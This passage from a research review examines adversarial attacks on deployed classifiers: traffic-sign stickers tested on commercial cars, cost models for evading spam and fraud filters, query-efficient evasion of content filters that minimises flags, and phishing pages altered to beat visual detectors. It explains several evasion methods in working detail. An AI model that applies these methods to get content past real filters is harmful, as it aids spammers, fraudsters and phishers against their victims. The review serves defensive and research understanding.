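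Another reply is that the research is worthwhile even if it doesn't describe a practical security threat. In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), Catherine Olsson argues that small changes are a proof of concept, showing that researchers don't yet know how to make a model behave reliably even in a very simple setting. She says that experts usually understand this, but that journalists and people in policy often mistake the demonstrations for descriptions of a likely attack.

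Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, makes a similar point in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He says a picture of a cat that a model takes for guacamole is "not a real threat", but he values it as evidence of a weakness in all machine-learning models. In earlier slides, Carlini (2021) urged colleagues to attack real systems such as content filters and ad blockers, and said he cared less about whether a defence was robust than about whether it taught him something new. Serban and colleagues add a practical reason to study small changes that doesn't involve an attacker. Sensors wear out and data drift, and neither should make a model fail.

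This is a good defence of the research, and Gilmer and colleagues largely accept it. They suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning, with no claim about security. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that this basic research may later matter for the security problems the paper describes. That is possible, although the early defences carried over poorly to other kinds of attack. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the topic is popular because researchers can define the problem in one short equation and don't need to know about any particular application.

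### Tests on commercial cars

This leaves open whether altered signs work on cars people actually drive. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, and reports that it worked consistently in real driving. But success on one system doesn't show how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested existing attacks on four cars. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four were among these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

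The researchers chose three attacks that hide a sign from the detector: the later version of RP2 and two newer methods, SIB and FTE. Nobody had published code for them, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the original authors. They could not inspect the cars' software, so they computed each pattern on two publicly available detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars. They then printed the patterns, stuck them on stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park, and drove past at 5 mph. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

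The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, running each one three times. The attack worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for their patterns on unfamiliar models.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, original papers | Combinations that worked on the cars |
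|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

FTE had the best published record, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but did worst in these tests. Both successes in the tests were against the same car's stop sign recognition. That car was much easier to fool than the academic models, at least with the RP2 pattern that worked.

The low average understates the danger to that car. Two of the six patterns tried on its stop-sign recognition worked, and Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours to test a full set of 14 signs on one vehicle. An attacker who could rent the right model of car might find a working pattern in an afternoon, and it would probably fool other cars running the same software. Each additional junction would still need its own stickers. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) avoids this by putting a sticker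 of dots on the camera instead of the sign, but the attacker then needs physical access to the car.

### Why most of the signs failed

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs they had detected. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. In every trial, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object in memory for less than three seconds, but these systems seemed to store the sign until the car had passed its location, a design the researchers call spatial memorization.

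This makes hiding a sign much harder, because a single glimpse is enough for the car to store it. Suppose that the car has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign, and that the attack works with probability $x$ each time. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work every time. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to work only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

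If a detector has five chances to spot a sign and an attack works half the time on each, the attacker has about a 3% chance of hiding a real sign all five times and about a 97% chance of making a false sign appear at least once. Earlier papers averaged success over distance, so they would have scored both attacks at 50%.

Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of this formula to measurements on academic detectors, with the attacker given full access to the model, the most favourable setting for an attack. Average success fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2, from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE, and from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB. RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly from more than 20 metres away, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. If the system stores the detection from that stretch, the attack fails. The formula treats the chances of hiding the sign at different moments as independent,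 which probably makes hiding look harder than it is, since a sticker that fools a camera at one moment is likely to fool it again a moment later.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not store signs still resisted every attack, and the car that failed twice did store them. Wang and colleagues call memory only "one potential major factor". The slow driving may also have mattered. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres from the starting point to the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the systems had far longer than usual to detect the sign at least once. The researchers estimate that their results cover at least a third of American cars sold with sign recognition in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every sale by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

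Storing signs doesn't help if an attacker puts a bag over the sign, because the car can never detect it. $x$ is then 1 at every moment, and so is $x^m$, however many chances the car gets. The bag would also hide the sign from the driver, who could still have read it through the windscreen in all of these tests.

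## Spam and fraud filters and the cost of evasion

Spammers have little reason to hide their changes, because the people who receive an e-mail have no original to compare it with. A spammer can add a paragraph of unrelated text in plain view if that gets the message past the filter, but the message still has to sell something. Researchers who studied spam filters therefore measured an attack by its cost to the attacker, a decade before the panda picture was published.

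### The cheapest message that passes

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Spammers had already learned to insert innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation, and whenever the filters caught up they tried something else. In the game, every change to a message has a cost. The spammer wants the cheapest altered version $x'$ of a message $x$ that the filter $C$ will accept:

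$$\min_{x'} \; W(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x') = \text{innocent}$$

Here $W(x, x')$ is the total cost of the changes. The spammer leaves the message unchanged if this minimum exceeds $\Delta U$, the difference in value between a message that gets through and one that the filter blocks.

They worked out the details for naive Bayes, a simple type of filter that scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the scores and blocks any message whose total is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a message scores 7, so the spammer has to lower the score by at least 2 points. The table shows three ways to do this, with invented costs that combine effort and lost sales.

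| Edit | New score | Words changed | Cost to the spammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the product's name | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Replace "cheap" with "affordable" | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Add the harmless word "meeting" | 5 | 1 | 1 |

All three versions pass, and each differs from the original by one word. They would therefore be equal under a measure that counts changed words, as the L0 norm counts changed pixels. The spammer would add "meeting", even though it lowers the score least. If getting through is worth 5 units, replacing "cheap" would also be worthwhile, but dropping the product's name would not. A spammer who could only drop the name would send the original instead, and the filter would block it.

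A real message may need several edits. Finding the cheapest combination is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about choosing items with different values and weights, and nobody knows a fast method that solves every large case exactly. Dalvi and colleagues give an approximate method that is fast enough in practice, along with a quick test for when the spammer should give up. Let $r$ be the most points that any edit removes per unit of cost. Closing a gap of $G$ points then costs at least $G/r$, so no combination of edits is worthwhile if

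$$r < \frac{G}{\Delta U}$$

In the example, $G$ is 2 and $\Delta U$ is 5, so the spammer would give up if the best edit removed fewer than 0.4 points per unit of cost, but adding "meeting" removes 2 points per unit.

The defender can also calculate the costs of evasion. Dalvi and colleagues designed a filter that anticipates the spammer's best response, and they report that it greatly outperformed an ordinary filter in their spam experiments. They assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows every score in the filter, but they concede that in practice the two sides would probably have to guess at each other's costs.

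### Learning the filter from its answers

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and has to learn everything else by submitting messages. The attacker doesn't need a complete copy of the filter, only a cheap message that passes. Lowd and Meek write the cost of a message $x$ as

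$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

where $x^a$ is the message the attacker would ideally send, such as the most persuasive sales pitch. Each $x_i$ is one feature of the message, and $a_i$ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. They expected the product's name to have a much higher $a_i$ than most other words.

Their main theorem concerns linear filters, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results, as naive Bayes does. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can find a passing message that costs at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The number of queries grows polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

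The attacker changes the blocked message one feature at a time to match the accepted one. When the filter's decision flips, the last feature changed must have some weight. The attacker adjusts this feature until the message is almost exactly at the threshold, then moves the message a known distance from it. Next, the attacker changes each of the other features in turn and records how large a change flips the decision again. The smaller the change needed, the larger the feature's weight.

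Once the attacker knows the weights $w_i$, the rest is easy. Spending one unit of cost on feature $i$ moves the score by $|w_i|/a_i$, so the attacker should spend everything on the feature where that ratio is highest. If the ideal message is $G$ points above the threshold, the minimum cost is

$$G \cdot \min_i \frac{a_i}{|w_i|}$$

Words are harder to handle because each one is either in a message or not. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Without knowing which words matter, the attacker can still start from the accepted message and repeatedly undo a difference from the ideal message, or replace two differences with one, as long as the result still passes. This always ends with a message that has at most twice the minimum number of changes. But the guarantee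 treats all changes as equally bad for the spammer, so the message in the example could still lose the product's name.

Lowd and Meek's cost function closely resembles a norm, and it is the L1 norm when every $a_i$ is 1. The main difference is that its weights represent what the attacker loses, not what a viewer notices. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, say that researchers largely abandoned this cost-based approach for norms and other mathematical distances after Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in image classifiers.

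### One target or a million

Lowd and Meek's costs apply to a single message, but a spammer sends the same message to many people. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, called an attack scalable if its cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, and non-scalable, or targeted, if each victim requires separate effort.

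Suppose that a scalable attack costs \$10,000 to design and 1 cent for each copy, while a targeted attack has no design cost but takes \$50 of work per person. For $n$ targets, the two cost the same when

$$10{,}000 + 0.01\,n = 50\,n$$

which gives an $n$ of almost exactly 200.

| Targets | Scalable attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | \$10,000.10 | \$500 |
| 200 | \$10,002 | \$10,000 |
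| 1,000 | \$10,010 | \$50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | \$20,000 | \$50,000,000 |

With a million targets, the scalable attack costs 2 cents per target and makes a profit if the average target yields 3 cents. The targeted attacker needs more than \$50 from the average target. Herley concludes that targeted attackers must be able to identify and pick people who are worth much more than average. Since wealth and fame are concentrated in a few people, most people are not worth the effort. He offers this as one reason why so many people who neglect basic security come to no harm.

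The crossing point depends on the prices. If software could do the work for each target for \$1, the targeted attack would stay cheaper up to about 10,100 targets. Defenders can also move the crossing point. If a filter learns to block the mass-produced message after 100 copies, the attacker has spent \$10,001 on what targeted attacks would have achieved for \$5,000.

In Herley's terms, a universal attack makes the search for a working input a design cost, because the attacker does it once rather than for each target. Attacking a thousand people may therefore take less work with a conspicuous pattern that works everywhere than with a faint one that works on only one photograph.

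### What a fraudster would pay

Kireev and colleagues returned to attack costs because norms make little sense for the data that banks and websites use to detect fraud. This data usually comes in tables, where one column might hold an amount of money and the next a type of phone. The researchers ask whether changing a payment from \$200 to \$201, or the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, would be imperceptible, and neither question has a sensible answer. But a fraudster does have to pay for a new phone, or for software that imitates one.

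They replaced the norm limit with a limit on cost, and then let that limit depend on what the attacker stands to gain. If $g(x)$ is the gain from a successful attack starting from example $x$, and $c(x, x')$ is the cost of changing it to $x'$, the attacker's profit, or utility, is

$$u(x') = g(x) - c(x, x')$$

An attacker who wants a profit of at least $\tau$ will try to evade the filter only if the cost of doing so, $c(x,x')$, is at most $g(x) - \tau$, where $g(x)$ is the gain from succeeding. If $\tau$ is zero, no attacker would buy a \$20 stolen card to make a \$15 purchase, but many would buy one to make a \$2,000 purchase. A defender who assumes that every attacker has \$10 to spend will overestimate the risk of fraud on the small purchase and underestimate it on the large one.

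The researchers tried this on three datasets, covering about 3,400 Twitter accounts, 600,000 card payments and 300,000 home loan applications. They priced the changes, basing some prices on darknet markets (illicit online marketplaces). For payments, a different device cost 10 cents, a new e-mail address 20 cents and a new card \$20. For loan applications, a new SIM card cost \$10, temporarily transferring ownership of a car cost \$100, and each extra dollar of declared income cost a dollar.

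The attack is a greedy search. At each step it makes the change that moves the classifier's score furthest per dollar, the same ratio that Lowd and Meek used. In the median case, the result cost the minimum possible. On average it cost 1.8 times the minimum, and in a few cases more than 100 times.

With a budget of \$10, the attacker could not afford a new card and could change only the device and the e-mail address, which cost a matter of cents. These changes still succeeded on 45% of payments, averaged over three kinds of model. A budget of \$30 raised the success rate to 57%, and an unlimited budget raised it to 68%. The average successful attack made between \$10 and \$125, depending on the model.

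In the Twitter results, attackers with unlimited money could disguise 87% of accounts, but only 22% if they refused to spend more than an account was worth, which shows how far a success rate can overstate a threat. Kireev and colleagues measured an account's worth by its number of followers, in effect valuing each follower at a dollar. That seems generous, and a lower valuation would make even fewer attacks worthwhile.

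The loan results need more caution. The researchers report an average profit of \$400,000 to \$600,000 per successful attack, but they counted the whole loan as gain and deducted nothing for the chance of getting caught. Their framework allows such a deduction, which is also the natural place to account for visibility in a cost model, since a change that makes an investigator suspicious raises the attacker's expected loss.

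One defence is to ignore every feature an attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues used this as a baseline, because a more complicated defence is worthwhile only if it is more accurate.

| Data | The model's task | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without changeable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | Spot bots | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Card payments | Spot fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Home loans | Predict who will repay | 68.0% | 55.6% |

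For Twitter accounts, the simple defence barely reduces the model's performance, so the researchers tried no others. For loans, it leaves a model that does little better than guessing. For loans and payments, they tried training the model on attacks, first with the same budget for every attack and then with a budget that depended on the attacker's gain.

Training with a fixed budget protected the model only against attackers who spent no more than the defender had assumed. On the loan data, it did little against attackers who adjusted their spending to the size of the loan, and some settings increased their profit. Training with budgets based on the attacker's gain worked better against these attackers and about as well against those who did not adjust their spending. Even a version trained only against attackers seeking a profit of \$1 million cut the attackers' success rate by 40% with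 no loss of accuracy.

Kireev and colleagues admit that a defender has to know a lot for this to work, including the attacker's aim, budget, costs and valuation of each target. The costs are the easiest to estimate, because a lower bound is enough. A model that withstands an attacker who can buy cards for \$20 will also withstand one who has to pay \$40. But a leak of stolen cards that brought the price down to \$5 would make the original estimate unsafe.

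### Counting the queries that get flagged

The costs in these models cover what the attacker finally submits, but not the failed attempts that came first. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually do count those attempts, and they give every query the same weight. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that a social media site reacts very differently to a holiday photograph and a pornographic one. Nobody minds the first, but a few of the second can get an account suspended. They call a query flagged if the model labels it as bad, whatever the picture really shows, and propose this measure of cost:

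$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

$Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, and $c_0$ is the small cost of each query. $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number of queries that the model flags, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the additional cost of each flagged query.

Existing attacks did badly by this measure. In tests on ordinary photographs, at least half of every attack's queries were flagged. The RayS attack needed a median of only 328 queries to get within the common limit of 8 out of 255, but 244 of them were flagged.

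The waste comes from the way these attacks measure distance. The attacker has a banned picture and an altered version that the filter accepts, and needs to find how far the altered version can move back towards the original before the filter flags it. Most attacks use a binary search, which tests the midpoint of the remaining interval and halves the interval each time. With 1,000 possible steps, this takes about 10 queries, and the filter flags half of them on average.

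Debenedetti and colleagues compare the problem to finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Similarly, an attacker can start from the accepted version and move towards the banned one in single steps, stopping at the first flag. This may take 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only one. An attacker who can accept two flags can take large steps first and then small ones, which needs at most about 63 queries. The RayS attack also lets the attacker stop as soon as a new direction is clearly better, often without a single flag.

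The researchers tested this on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures and allowing changes of up to 32 out of 255. The service doesn't punish anyone for submitting such pictures, so to estimate the penalties an attacker would face on a real platform, they used Facebook's published rule that an account gets a one-day restriction after seven violations.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed at seven flags each |
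|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Stealthy RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The original attack is better if only total queries count, because the stealthy version makes 86 more. But the stealthy version also triggers 93 fewer flags, so it is better overall if a flag is at least about as bad for the attacker as an ordinary upload. On real platforms, a flag is probably much worse than that. Facebook lets users put 1,000 photographs in an album, and Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day, so Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that one flagged query is as bad for the attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones.

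"Stealthy" here means that the attack does not trigger the filter. The researchers say that the changes are noticeable, at four times the common limit, but that the pictures are still recognisably sexual, which is enough for an attacker who wants to post them.

The trade-off is much worse for attacks that use the L2 norm. The stealthiest of these cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed hundreds of times as many queries in total. In the test on ordinary photographs, they avoided roughly 340 flags but needed more than a million extra queries, which is worthwhile only if a flag costs more than about 3,300 ordinary queries. That threshold falls inside the estimated range, so whether they are worthwhile depends on the platform. Debenedetti and colleagues say that these attacks may not be worth using on a real system.

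Later critics think Debenedetti and colleagues misjudged the cost of queries, though in opposite directions. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) says they overlooked the cost of ordinary queries, which can number in the millions for every hundred flagged ones. This is a little unfair, because their formula includes that cost and they report both counts, but they often set it to zero when designing and comparing attacks. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. Seventy-nine rejected versions of the same photograph would look odd to anyone who saw them together. Spreading them over 12 accounts helps only if the platform doesn't compare accounts, and Debenedetti and colleagues did not analyse defences that look for patterns across queries.

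The attack also scales badly. Posting a thousand pictures would take about 12,000 accounts, unless the attacker can reuse restricted accounts or find a change that works on several pictures. Attacking a substitute model avoids flagged queries, but it succeeds less often.

### When a higher cost deters

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that increasing the computing time an attack needs doesn't make a defence more robust. If producing an adversarial example takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, they consider the second no more robust. They also say that researchers shouldn't limit an imagined attacker to fewer than several thousand steps of computation.

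Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and found that seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker. They broke six of those completely and one partially. In several cases, the designers had dismissed a stronger attack as needing too much computation. One defence resized each picture at random and added a random border before classifying it. Its designers thought an attack covering many of the possible versions would be "computationally impossible", and reported 32.8% accuracy against their own strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of random versions and reduced the accuracy to zero.

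Still, whether a ten-second search matters depends on how often the attacker has to run it. Say a spammer rents a processor for \$2 an hour and expects to earn \$1,000 from a million messages. If one altered message works for everybody, searching for ten seconds instead of one adds half a cent to the cost of the whole campaign, and Athalye and colleagues are plainly right. If every recipient's filter is different and each message needs its own search, a million one-second searches cost about \$560, which leaves a profit, but a million ten-second searches cost about \$5,600, which is more than the campaign earns. The model is no more robust in the second case, since any given message can still get through, but the spammer has no financial reason to run the campaign.

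Defences also require computing power. In his doctoral thesis at Umeå University in Sweden, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) reports that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, meaning that the work grows only in proportion to the size of the task, and concludes that this gives them a computational advantage over defenders. Kireev and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Their search could disguise one payment in seconds, but training a model to resist it would have required thousands of disguised payments, too many for a defender with limited computing power, so they had to train on a faster approximation.

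Meyers also argues that common measures of robustness poorly predict how a model will do against real attacks. He developed a measure that predicts when a model will fail under attack, then extended it to real-world costs. Developers can use the measure to reject weak designs early. According to the thesis, cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy. If that result holds elsewhere, some defenders could narrow the gap without a larger budget.

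The model of Dalvi and colleagues implies that an attacker who wants money will stop only when evasion costs more than it earns. If a spammer gains 5 units from each message that gets through, raising the cost of altering a message from 1 unit to 4 reduces the spammer's profit but does not stop the attack, while raising it to 6 does. The defender therefore has to compare the attacker's gain over a whole campaign with the cost of the cheapest method available. For example, making adversarial stickers harder to design does not protect a stop sign if an attacker can still cover it with a bag that costs a few cents.

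The cost of evasion also needs to be well above the attacker's gain, because attacks get cheaper. The first attack of the kind that Debenedetti and colleagues studied needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later researchers cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. If evading a defence had cost only slightly more than the gain when the first attack appeared, the defence would have stopped deterring attackers within a few years.

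Making evasion expensive can stop people who are trying to make a living from fraud or spam. It is less reliable against someone with a grudge, who may be willing to spend a weekend and use a dozen accounts to get one humiliating photograph past a filter.

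## Phishing pages and the people who read them

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or another well-known company so that visitors will type in their passwords. The attacker must get the page past an automated detector and then convince a person. Phishing is therefore a good test of whether visible changes handicap an attacker, because the victim looks straight at the altered page and has reason to be suspicious.

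Many phishing detectors compare a page's logo, or a screenshot of the whole page, with stored examples from known brands. They raise an alarm if the match is close but the web address doesn't belong to the brand. A perfect copy of a PayPal page is therefore easy to catch. The phisher has to make the page look less like PayPal to the detector while still convincing visitors, who can compare it only with their memory of the original. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the page has to be non-suspicious but not indistinguishable from the original.

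### A hundred pages from one detector

At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry repeatedly told academics that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tried to find out whether this was true. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. They then asked a security company for data from a phishing detector it used commercially.

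In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers took 100 of the others, and two people tried to work out what each attacker had done to evade the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts and uses some of the same pages.

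| Apparent tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Four other tactics, such as background patterns | 3 to 10 each |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tactics. Visitors could see nearly all of these changes, and none requires mathematics. Apruzzese and colleagues say attackers have known such tricks for decades.

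These pages are weaker evidence than they first appear. Yuan and colleagues describe them as having bypassed the detector, but Apruzzese and colleagues describe pages that the detector could not classify confidently and that went to human experts. A page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate would never have reached those experts, so the sample may have missed the most successful attacks. Nobody can confirm the tactics without asking the attackers, because a blurry logo could be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy.

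### Facebook's spam filter and a hacking contest

One member of the team worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and the paper also describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that each mix machine learning with other techniques. The upper layers block attacks that depend on volume, including those that send many queries. Deep learning is most useful at the bottom, where little spam arrives. The final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so spammers may not learn what gave them away. The query attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues studied would be hard to carry out here, because they need a clear answer to each attempt.

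This case is more about the defence than the attackers' tactics. The evidence on attackers is a general statement that only a small share of malicious actions get through and that those take huge effort.

The remaining case is a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, the organiser's account, contestants earned a point for each combination of page and model where they got the model to put the probability of phishing below 0.1, up to a maximum of 70. Ties went to the team that had made fewer queries. Nine participants entered, and the winner scored all 70 points with 320 queries, about four and a half per point.

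The winner was also the last of the leading teams to submit a solution. The third-place team used 608 queries but submitted first. Both teams relied entirely on what they knew about phishing and detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that time matters more than the number of queries, and that an attack which saves queries may take much longer. The contest illustrates this, but the order of submission doesn't show how long each team worked, since a team that submitted late may have started late.

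The scoring also influenced the tactics. A contestant writing on Securelist, a security blog, says the team had planned to copy the models and attack the copies. But by then the leader had a perfect score from only 343 queries, and copying would have needed far more. The team relied instead on "domain expertise and pure chance". An attacker with unlimited free queries might have copied the models.

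### Costs missing from the research

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. They counted 88 on adversarial machine learning, of which 78 dealt only with deep learning. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and those figures covered only expenses. None measured the attacker's time and skill. Papers on attacks usually counted queries, while papers on defences measured how much the defence reduced performance.

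The missing costs may be the largest. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a remark that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common marks, not computing an adversarial example. Such a tool must do more than mass-produce one page, because a company that identifies one copy can block all the identical ones.

Papers may use the same term for different attackers. In some, a "white-box" attacker has the model and its training data, and in others only the model. Two papers may therefore report similar success rates even though the attacker in one knew much more.

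Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to specify what an attacker wants from the whole system, what the attacker knows and can do, and what the attack costs, including human labour. They argue that developers won't build a defence against an unlikely attack. They also see value in defences that stop only poorly informed attackers, because such attackers are more common. This standard is lower than the one Athalye and colleagues applied, and it is reasonable only while well-informed attackers remain rare.

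### Which changes made people suspicious

Yuan and colleagues tested whether phishing pages altered to evade a detector still fool people. They trained a detector that caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They altered phishing pages in four ways and kept examples that evaded the detector. The changes were a row of small images at the foot of the page, typos in the text, a password displayed in plain text and a new background picture.

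The researchers recruited 470 Americans through Prolific and divided them into two equal groups. Everyone saw screenshots of 15 pages, each showing a different brand, and rated them from 1 (definitely phishing) to 6 (definitely legitimate). Seven of the pages were legitimate. For the first group, the other eight were ordinary phishing pages. The second group instead saw one page with each of the four changes, plus four real evasive pages from the 100 in the earlier study.

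| Phishing page | Share of answers that called it phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered | 51% |
| Real evasive pages | 63% |
| Laboratory page with typos | 85% |
| Laboratory pages with the other three changes | 50% to 56% |

Small typos therefore did make people much more suspicious than a new background did. The finding also holds in a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and their familiarity with each brand:

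$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{page}} + \beta_{\text{brand}} + u$$

$P$ is the chance that a participant classifies the page correctly, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, $\beta_{\text{page}}$ is the effect of the page type, $\beta_{\text{brand}}$ is the effect of knowing the brand and visiting its site, and $u$ is the participant's general ability. For typos, $\beta_{\text{page}}$ was 1.723 relative to an ordinary phishing page, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1.723}$, or about 5.6. For the background, it was −0.075, too small to distinguish from no effect.

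The ratings measured suspicion, so the participants' written reasons are better evidence of what they noticed. Of the 93 usable comments on pages with typos, 69 mentioned the typos, while three of the 89 on pages with a new background mentioned the background. The other participants may have missed the new background or seen it and thought nothing of it, and either would help a phisher. The second is plausible because companies often redesign their pages but rarely misspell their own names.

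The study probably exaggerates the effect of typos. Participants knew they were looking for phishing, and many people have learned that bad spelling is a warning sign. Seeing one misspelled page may also have led them to check the spelling on the rest. The screenshots left out web addresses, and each change came in only one basic design. People recognised 57% of the pages where the background clashed with other parts of the page, compared with 46% where it blended in.

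Yuan and colleagues conclude that the other three changes were about as effective on people as no change. That is a little too strong, because their figures for the visible password are compatible with an increase in the odds of up to about 60%, roughly the increase they found for the real evasive pages.

Regular visitors to a brand's website were slightly worse than other people at telling its real pages from phishing imitations. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these visitors were overconfident.

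Their work followed *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* by Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), who showed people 18 pages that had evaded part of a real detector. Those participants didn't know the study was about phishing, which is closer to ordinary browsing. However, the researchers included no unaltered phishing pages for comparison, so they could not show whether the evasive changes meant that fewer people were fooled.

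### When an obvious change is worthwhile

Most people saw through the typos, but a phisher might still want to use them. The share of intended victims who fall for a page is roughly

$$P(\text{page passes the detector}) \times P(\text{person believes it})$$

In Yuan and colleagues' study, an unaltered page had about a 2% chance of passing the detector and a 49% chance of convincing a participant, so it would fool about 1% of its targets. A page with typos would fool 15% if it were certain to pass, and would still fool slightly more than the unaltered page if it had only a 7% chance of passing. A new background would be a much better choice for an attacker, since a page with one would fool about half of its targets if it were certain to pass.

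These figures come from a laboratory detector and unusually alert people, so they don't predict how many victims a real page would have. But they show why a phisher might accept a change that most people find suspicious.

### More recent evidence from real phishing

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. Four of the six relied on logos, and about 60% of the pages those four missed had visible changes. These included 458 outdated logos, which may not have been deliberate tricks. In the other 40%, the logo looked similar to a genuine one.

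Ji and colleagues suggest that some of the similar logos may be adversarial examples, because many scored just below the alarm threshold. For one detector, Phishpedia, 190 of the 206 similar logos they analysed scored between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. This is weak evidence, because every page that a detector misses must score below its threshold, and a good copy that lost some quality in processing could easily score in the same range.

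The team also compared visible and faint changes. They altered the logos on genuine pages from 110 brands and paired the pages with lookalike web addresses. Phishpedia caught 68% of the pages with unaltered logos, 59% after faint changes from standard attack algorithms, and 53% after various visible changes. Removing the logo reduced detection to 11%. Ji and colleagues did not show these pages to people, so they could not measure how many visitors would trust a login page with no logo.

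*A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,551 malicious messages that had passed every filter at five companies over ten months. Most belonged to small, carefully planned attacks. Many attackers had registered their websites weeks in advance, because filters treat new ones as suspicious. Others put a QR code in the message so that the victim would open the page on a personal phone, which the company's defences usually don't cover.

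These phishers were not simply lazy. They were willing to plan for weeks, but they put their effort into keeping security software away from the page, which works whatever model the software uses. The sample is biased because it includes only messages that somebody recognised and reported.

### When a robust model is worth paying for

Companies might not need to defend against sophisticated methods if attackers rarely use them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most applications do not immediately need a robust model, because either an attack is unlikely or a remedy outside machine learning works better.

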